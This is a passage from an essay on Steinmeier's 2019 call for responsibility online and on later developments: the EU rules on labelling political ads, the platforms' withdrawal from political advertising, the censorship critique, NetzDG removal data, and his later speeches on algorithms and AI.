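The German states acted first, with a Media Treaty that requires online political advertising to clearly identify whoever placed or commissioned it. The EU's much more detailed law began with a plan for democracy that the European Commission (2025) dates to 2020. The Commission published a draft in November 2021, and the final law entered into force on 9 April 2024, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Most of its provisions applied from 10 October 2025. Under the law, member states cannot have stricter or looser transparency rules of their own.

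The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) defines political advertising broadly. It covers paid messages from parties, candidates and other political actors, unless these are purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law. Ordinary unpaid posts carry no labelling duty, so a demagogue who writes his own posts and relies on others to share them does not have to label them.

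A hypothetical case shows what the regulation changes. Suppose that two weeks before the European election of May 2019, Fair Fuel Saxony, an association controlled by a Hamburg fuel trader, pays Facebook to show men over 50 in rural Saxony an advertisement claiming that Brussels will take away their diesel cars. A pensioner near Bautzen sees the advertisement.

Some information about political advertisers was already available when Steinmeier spoke. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) says that since 2018 the company had made political advertisers prove who they were, add a "paid for by" line and appear in a public archive. A written statement to the Bundestag in spring 2019 confirms that Facebook and Twitter had archives for political advertisements placed in Germany, and that Google planned one for April.

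| What the pensioner might ask | On Facebook in May 2019 | Under Regulation 2024/900 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this political advertising? | Yes, from the "paid for by" line | Yes, on a prominent label that stays when people share the ad |
| Who placed it? | The name the association supplied | The association |
| Who controls the association? | No answer | The Hamburg fuel trader |
| What did it cost? | A rough range | The amounts paid, and how the publisher calculated them |
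| Where did the money come from? | No answer | Whether it was public or private, and from inside or outside the EU |
| Why am I seeing it? | The age, sex and region of the people reached, and a partial explanation | The groups targeted, the kinds of data used, and the reasons for choosing them |

In 2019 much depended on how carefully Facebook checked advertisements. In October 2018 Vice News reporters had applied to run advertisements "paid for by" each of the 100 US senators, and Facebook approved all of them. The regulation bars publishers from running an advertisement if they cannot complete or correct missing information without delay. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's annual turnover. If the fuel trader were Swiss, nobody in the EU could legally sell the association political advertising in the three months before the election.

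The regulation also limits targeting, which Steinmeier had not asked for in the translated passages. Facebook could use the pensioner's personal data to target him only if it had collected the data from him directly and he had given explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. If he refused, Facebook would have to offer him an equivalent service without political advertising. Nobody may use profiles based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or health. The Cambridge Analytica data would not have met the first condition, because most of it was collected through a quiz that people's friends had taken, not from the people themselves.

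### The companies leave the market

In practice, the pensioner would not see this advertisement on Facebook today. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop taking political advertising in the EU, and Meta announced the same in July 2025, as Reuters reported in *Meta to halt political advertising in EU from October, blames EU rules* (2025). Meta's ban took effect on 6 October 2025, four days before the EU rules began to apply. TikTok and LinkedIn do not take political advertising either.

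Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. It complained in particular that the limits on targeting would leave it with a product that did not work for advertisers or users, and that regulators might still reject. Meta sells personalised advertising, so it has an obvious interest in opposing those limits. But by its own account it had been labelling political advertisements for seven years and was proud of it, so a duty to name the sponsor would probably not have driven it away on its own. The consent rule is a likelier cause, because many users would refuse and the targeted audience would shrink. The EU put both rules into one law, and Meta's labels disappeared along with the advertisements.

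Politicians can still post for free, which favors those whose posts spread without payment, and outrage tends to spread well. A little-known district council candidate who might once have spent €200 to reach her own town has lost that cheap option.

Calabrese (2026), in *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, a guide for charities and campaign groups, finds that the regulation itself requires fairly little of them and that their difficulties come from the platforms' own policies. Google largely follows the EU's definition, but Meta also bans advertisements on "social issues", even when they have no link to an election or a bill. Facebook has frozen some groups' existing campaigns. An advertisement may say "donate to organisation X" but not "support our work on climate change", and groups now write "celebrate women's rights" instead of "support women's rights".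 Some advertise branded merchandise because Meta allows it. Steinmeier had wanted political advertisers to identify themselves, but some are now looking for ways to avoid automated detection, and Calabrese mentions a typeface that makes political text harder for such tools to detect.

Researchers have also lost access to the companies' archives of political advertisements, which the companies shut when they left the market. A public European archive is supposed to keep every online political advertisement for seven years, with the sponsor, the cost and the source of the money. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a pilot version opened on 12 October 2026, and the Commission has yet to announce when the first full version will start. The archive will receive no new political advertisements from Meta or Google as long as they stay out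 of the market.

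## How was the speech received, and how did he develop its argument?

Few published reactions to the speech are easy to find, and most describe it without judging it. DW based its article on reports from two news agencies, dpa and the Protestant epd, and quoted no responses. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, whose director also spoke at re:publica, gave the speech half a sentence in *Johan Rockström speaks at re:publica conference in Berlin*, describing it as a call for a fair and democratic debating culture online. netzpolitik.org, which Beckedahl founded and which seemed a likely source of criticism, published an intern's look back at his first re:publica. The teaser on the site's page *Schlagwort: Lage der Nation* advertises a colourful, dazzling programme and does not mention the president.

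The consultancy Kekst CNC gives the warmest account. In a note, it calls the speech an "impassioned appeal" and reports that the speech spread quickly through the conference's "echo chamber" and set off intensive debate beyond the tech community. It does not name anyone who took part in that debate.

The one trace of the speech's reception is *Angst vor Wahlmanipulation* (2019), from the think tank Interface, then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. It announces a panel discussion, listed three days after the speech, that used Steinmeier's demand for labels of origin as its starting point. The guests included Konstantin Kuhle of the liberal Free Democrats, Joana Cotar of the AfD and the think tank's own Alexander Sängerlaub. The panel was to address the more basic questions of whether false news really changes how people vote and whether Donald Trump could have won without Twitter.

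At the Kirchentag six weeks later, Steinmeier (2019), in *Zukunftsvertrauen in der digitalen Moderne*, quoted a "large newspaper", which he did not name, as calling re:publica the high mass of the digital world and finding it almost like a Kirchentag. He granted that both events had cardboard stools. These remarks were about the conference and leave open how its audience received his speech.

### The charge of censorship

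Johannes Stern published the harshest reading on the World Socialist Web Site on 14 May. He starts from the principle that freedom of opinion is a right people hold against the state. In his view, a head of state who ties that freedom to "responsibility" makes it conditional, and the people in power will then decide who meets the condition. He expects them to accept opinions as responsible if they follow the line of the established parties and the mainstream media, and to have all others "regulated", which he takes to mean censored.

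He supports this with his own side's experience. On the World Socialist Web Site, he writes that Facebook had repeatedly blocked accounts that criticised war or police violence, and that Google was censoring the site itself. Germany's domestic intelligence agency had just listed his party, the Socialist Equality Party, as left-wing extremist for the first time. The party was standing in the European election and the article ends with a campaign appeal, but a party that the state is watching has better reason than most to ask who will decide what counts as agitation.

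The quoted passages do not support the headline. In them, Steinmeier asked for labels on information, for the sponsors of targeted political messages to identify themselves, and for companies to act on their responsibility, but he did not ask anyone to delete a post. He mentioned the NetzDG without praising it and said that it would be necessary to "argue over" further rules. Stern reports that he wanted the companies to enforce their guidelines "more aggressively", but that phrase is Stern's. The idea that the "raging paper tigers" were socialists is also Stern's. Steinmeier named no group, and in his later speeches he mostly had the far right in mind.

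In German constitutional law, the ban on censorship in Article 5 only forbids the state to require approval before publication, which Steinmeier did not propose. Stern uses the word more broadly, for any pressure from above that makes opinions disappear, and in that sense he is partly right. A label leaves a post online, but an undefined "responsibility" that could lead to a fine may give platforms a reason to remove it.

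The companies were already deleting more content. DW noted that in the weeks before the speech, Facebook had banned white nationalist content, several British far-right groups, and the American and British provocateurs Alex Jones and Milo Yiannopoulos. Steinmeier's use of "finally" suggested that he thought the companies had done too little, while Stern thought they had done far too much.

### Did the NetzDG lead platforms to remove lawful posts?

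How serious Stern's worry is depends on what companies do under this kind of pressure, and Germany had been finding out since January 2018. The networks' own reports for the first half of that year give these figures:

| Network | Complaints or reported items | Share that led to removal or blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 11% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% |

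The networks turned down most complaints. If fear of fines had made them delete whatever anyone complained about, they would have deleted a much higher share.

The figures do not show how many of the deleted posts were lawful, because Facebook and YouTube checked posts against their own house rules first, and against German law only if they passed. Those rules forbid much that the criminal code allows. Facebook's NetzDG complaint form was also hard to find, so most users pressed the ordinary "report" button. Facebook left those complaints out, which made its total tiny. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for an incomplete report.

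The networks certainly made mistakes, as when Twitter blocked the satirical magazine Titanic in the first days of 2018 for a parody of the AfD politician Beatrix von Storch. Those who investigated whether such mistakes were systematic disagreed. The justice ministry's 2020 evaluation found no clear evidence of systematic over-removal. A year later, the Leipzig media lawyer Marc Liesching argued that the law had pushed the networks to delete more under their house rules, where its effect would not show up in the statistics. The published figures fit both views because outsiders could not see the deleted posts.

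In 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for wide freedom of expression, collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Its researchers noted which comments disappeared and had lawyers assess whether those were lawful. In Germany, 99.7 per cent of the comments that disappeared from Facebook and 98.9 per cent of those from YouTube were lawful. These figures do not by themselves show that the NetzDG led to the removal of lawful comments, because the share was at least 87.5 per cent in every case, including in France and Sweden, which had no law with the NetzDG's deadlines. A comment can also disappear because its author or the page's owner deleted it.

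So a great many lawful comments disappear from large platforms, but there is only weak evidence that the NetzDG is the main cause. Germany's slightly higher figures are compatible with the law having some effect. Stern's objection is therefore fair against an undefined duty of "responsibility", which a company can meet by applying its own rules, without court oversight. The objection has little force against a label showing who paid for an advertisement.

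The dispute has continued since the NetzDG's deadlines ceased to apply. In October 2026 the AfD's parliamentary group introduced a bill that it said would secure freedom of opinion on social networks, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf für Meinungsfreiheit in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026).

### From bad manners to power

Steinmeier kept returning to the subject, and in each speech he explained a little more of what he meant by "responsibility". He next spoke about it on 27 May 2019, the day after the European election, at DW's Global Media Forum conference. DW reported that he attacked the power of a few tech firms and also warned politicians against blaming technology for the changes in the media.

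His remarks about the election fit awkwardly with the rest of his argument. He complained that positions on social media were often black and white, with "no incentive to compromise", and that people treated anyone who disagreed as an enemy. But he welcomed a German turnout of more than 61 per cent, and credited the campaign's "high level of polarization" with showing voters how much Europe mattered to them. Fierce argument may well both sour debate and bring people to the polls, but Steinmeier did not discuss how to reduce the hostility without lowering turnout.

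At the Kirchentag in June, Steinmeier widened the subject from debate to digital technology as a whole. He recalled a remark that had stayed with him from Canton, in southern China, where the young head of a robot factory told him, almost in passing, that if everything worked, "we won't need people here any more". He proposed an "ethics of digitalisation", a set of basic rules for the digital future, and said that it needed no new philosophy, only a translation of what had already made the country strong. Its first question was whether a technology gives people more control over their own lives or hands that control to somebody else.

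He then listed things that he said people could do "already today". They could:

- make algorithms easier to follow, and regularly check how they work and reach their results
- program learning computers so that they neither discriminate nor patronise
- oblige companies to choose default settings that protect privacy
- set up bodies to enforce people's privacy against large companies
- extend social security to people who work through platforms
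- agree that humans must always make the important decisions about life and death, family and love, in the end.

Computers that do not discriminate are much harder to achieve than privacy-friendly defaults, which had been a legal duty in the EU since May 2018, because "discriminate" has more than one reasonable meaning. Steinmeier gave the example of a woman applying for a loan. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had proved in 2016 that if two groups repay at different rates, an imperfect scoring system cannot treat them equally by every common standard. If a given score means the same risk in both groups, the system will generally make more mistakes of one kind about one of them. Even if the algorithm is checked, somebody still has to choose which inequality to accept.

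The last item depends on the words "in the end". A doctor who approves a computer's ranking of patients in ten seconds has formally made the final decision. Steinmeier allowed for "all technical help" and did not say how much thinking the human must still do.

He also wanted Europe to offer a third way between American digital capitalism and Chinese state surveillance, while still seeking agreement with both countries on some minimum ethical standards. He cited medical ethics as a precedent, where he said the first joint steps had succeeded.

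### The industry's reply and the ethics project

Bitkom, the trade body of Germany's digital industry, responded with a friendly press release (Bitkom, 2019). Its president, Achim Berg, supported a broad public debate but wanted it to emphasize the opportunities far more. He named climate-friendly transport, better diagnoses for an ageing population and homes where old people could live independently for longer. He called artificial intelligence the key technology of the digital age.

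Both men said that digitalisation is not a force of nature to which people are helplessly exposed. Steinmeier concluded that people should interrupt the game and check its rules, while Berg concluded that they should seize their chances with determination. The industry gave up very little by agreeing to a debate. At the Kirchentag, Steinmeier had called the power of the five Silicon Valley companies the most urgent task, but the press release does not mention it.

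The debate did take place, on a fairly large scale. The "Ethics of Digitalisation" project opened at Steinmeier's official residence, Schloss Bellevue, in summer 2020, and he received its results there on 7 February 2022. In Steinmeier (2022), *Ergebnispräsentation des Projekts „Ethik der Digitalisierung“*, he thanked 151 young researchers from 51 countries. A private foundation, Stiftung Mercator, funded the project, and an international network of research centres ran it, including institutes in Berlin and Hamburg, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the Digital Asia Hub in Singapore. The researchers gave particular attention to automatic content moderation, in which software decides at scale which posts stay up. Steinmeier had not specified this part of "responsibility" in his re:publica speech.

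Some critics had asked why Germany was organising global discussions of ethics when it should be learning to innovate. Steinmeier acknowledged this criticism and conceded that German and European firms were often late with digital business models and that schools and health offices had a lot of catching up to do. But he denied that Germany had to choose between ethics and innovation. He argued that good competition needs a clear framework, and that without a debate about standards in many countries, global competition would drive them down to the lowest level.

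Steinmeier's reply is a good answer to people who think ethics is a waste of time, but it is less convincing to those who doubt that a report by 151 researchers will restrain a company with two billion users. He seems to have shared some of that doubt. In the same speech he welcomed the "very concrete" laws on their way in Brussels, and said it would be even better if the platforms finally lived up to their responsibility voluntarily. He had also used the word "finally" at re:publica almost three years earlier.

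### After Halle

On Yom Kippur, 9 October 2019, a far-right gunman tried to storm the synagogue in Halle, failed to break down the door, and killed two people nearby. Eight days later, at an event of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, Steinmeier spoke far more sharply than he had in May. He said in *Demokratie unter Druck* (Steinmeier, 2019) that Halle and a long series of earlier attacks had all grown out of words, and that anyone who showed even the slightest understanding for hatred and agitation shared the guilt.

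Some evidence supports the link between online hatred and violence. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee feeling on Facebook ran high, attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in places where more people used the site, and that the effect faded during internet outages. Their finding concerns how often attacks happen and cannot explain why a particular gunman acted. The remark about guilt is harder to defend. "Understanding" can mean sympathy or wanting to know why people hold an opinion, and a president who wants citizens to keep talking to each other should distinguish the two more clearly.

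Steinmeier appears to have seen the danger. He said that drawing a line does not mean breaking off the conversation, and he thought people misunderstood this far too often. He proposed new "round tables", named after the meetings where East Germans of very different views negotiated their country's future in 1989 and 1990.

Steinmeier's practical demand was narrower than his rhetoric, because he asked first for stricter enforcement of existing rules. He mentioned Renate Künast, a Green politician whom Facebook users had abused in obscene terms, and whom a Berlin court had just told to put up with the abuse as protected opinion. He suggested that it might be time for Germany's highest courts to consider the balance between free speech and personal honour in the digital age. The Federal Constitutional Court did so in her case and found that the lower courts had not weighed her rights properly.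 Steinmeier expressly welcomed the decision in February 2022.

This is evidence against Stern's prediction. Steinmeier looked to judges and published laws to settle what people may say. He also acted on that view once, though it did him some political harm. In 2020 parliament passed a hate crime law that would have required networks to report certain criminal posts, with user data, to the federal police. Steinmeier withheld his signature because the Constitutional Court had just struck down similar rules on access to such data. He signed in March 2021, after parliament had fixed the law.

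### A fault in the business model

In the same month, two months after Trump's supporters had stormed the US Capitol, Steinmeier gave his fullest account of what the platforms do wrong. At re:publica he had complained that lies and news look alike in a feed. In Steinmeier (2021), *Demokratie und digitale Öffentlichkeit*, he turned to why a post appears there at all. The argument goes roughly as follows:

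1. Social networks live on advertising, so they need people's attention at almost any price.
2. Their algorithms therefore select content by two criteria: what keeps this user at the screen longest, and how much tailored advertising the company can sell meanwhile.
3. Nothing seems to hold people as well as outrage, fear and anger.
4. So the algorithms learn to make feeds ever more exciting, whether or not the content is true, and moderation is bad for business.
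5. A market with so few suppliers will not correct this, so the law has to.

This is a much better argument for regulation than the one he gave at re:publica, because here he identifies something the companies do themselves and could change. The third step is the weakest, since the experiments with American feeds only partly support it.

Steinmeier also said that the lie about the stolen election had spread at top speed through social media and had unleashed the attack on the Capitol. This is too simple, because the person who spread the lie most was the sitting president, Donald Trump, who also used television and a rally on the morning of the attack. The label of origin that Steinmeier had pressed for in 2019 would have changed nothing, because everyone already knew where the story came from.

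Perhaps for that reason he now raised a harder problem, which he called by its English name, "harmful content". He meant statements that are lawful individually but damage democracy when people repeat them by the million. This was the area that Stern had feared the state would enter. Steinmeier only asked questions about it. Should platforms delete such posts, suspend accounts or attach warnings? Could users check one another's work, as they do on Wikipedia? Should lawmakers ban targeted political advertising altogether? Was the business model compatible with democracy in the long run? His appeal to "responsibility" had become a list of choices, which he left to his guests, including Margrethe Vestager, by then responsible for the EU's digital policy.

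### The label returns, with artificial intelligence

By July 2024 Steinmeier had turned to artificial intelligence. He invited the Philippine journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, to a forum at Schloss Bellevue. According to his office, the Bundespräsidialamt, one question was which information could still serve as a reliable basis for public debate given deepfakes.

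In *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* (2024), Steinmeier said that disinformation was not new but that AI was making it massively worse, and that "something like" a seal of origin for information was needed. In 2019 he had wanted one mainly to show who was paying for a message. Now people might also need to know whether the person in a video ever said the words. The EU's AI Act, which he praised in the 2024 speech for its scope and speed, partly addresses this by requiring people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, though anyone who makes one to deceive is unlikely to comply.

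Steinmeier also raised the idea of a common European media platform under public-service rules, which would make Europeans less dependent on American or Chinese algorithms. This went further than anything in the 2019 speech, since it would mean building an alternative to the platforms as well as regulating them. He was unsure whether it was realistic and said the idea was already more than ten years old.

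Steinmeier was still making both parts of the argument in 2026. ntv's *Steinmeier warnt vor einseitigen Online-Debatten* (2026) reports that in June he called for people to listen to one another more and warned of one-sided debates online. *Steinmeier warnt vor KI-Missbrauch in der Politik* (2026), citing Der Spiegel, reports that he also warned against the misuse of AI in politics that month. *Steinmeier nennt KI Technologiefrage des 21. Jahrhunderts* (2026) reports that at the start of November he called AI the technological question of the century and warned of its possible effects on democratic societies.

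In 2024 Steinmeier hoped that Europe could set standards for the world by writing good rules. But *Steinmeier: Europa kann zur KI nicht Nein sagen*, by the news agency dpa-AFX (2026), reports that in November 2026 he said Europe must catch up with the United States and China in AI if it wants a say in regulating the technology.
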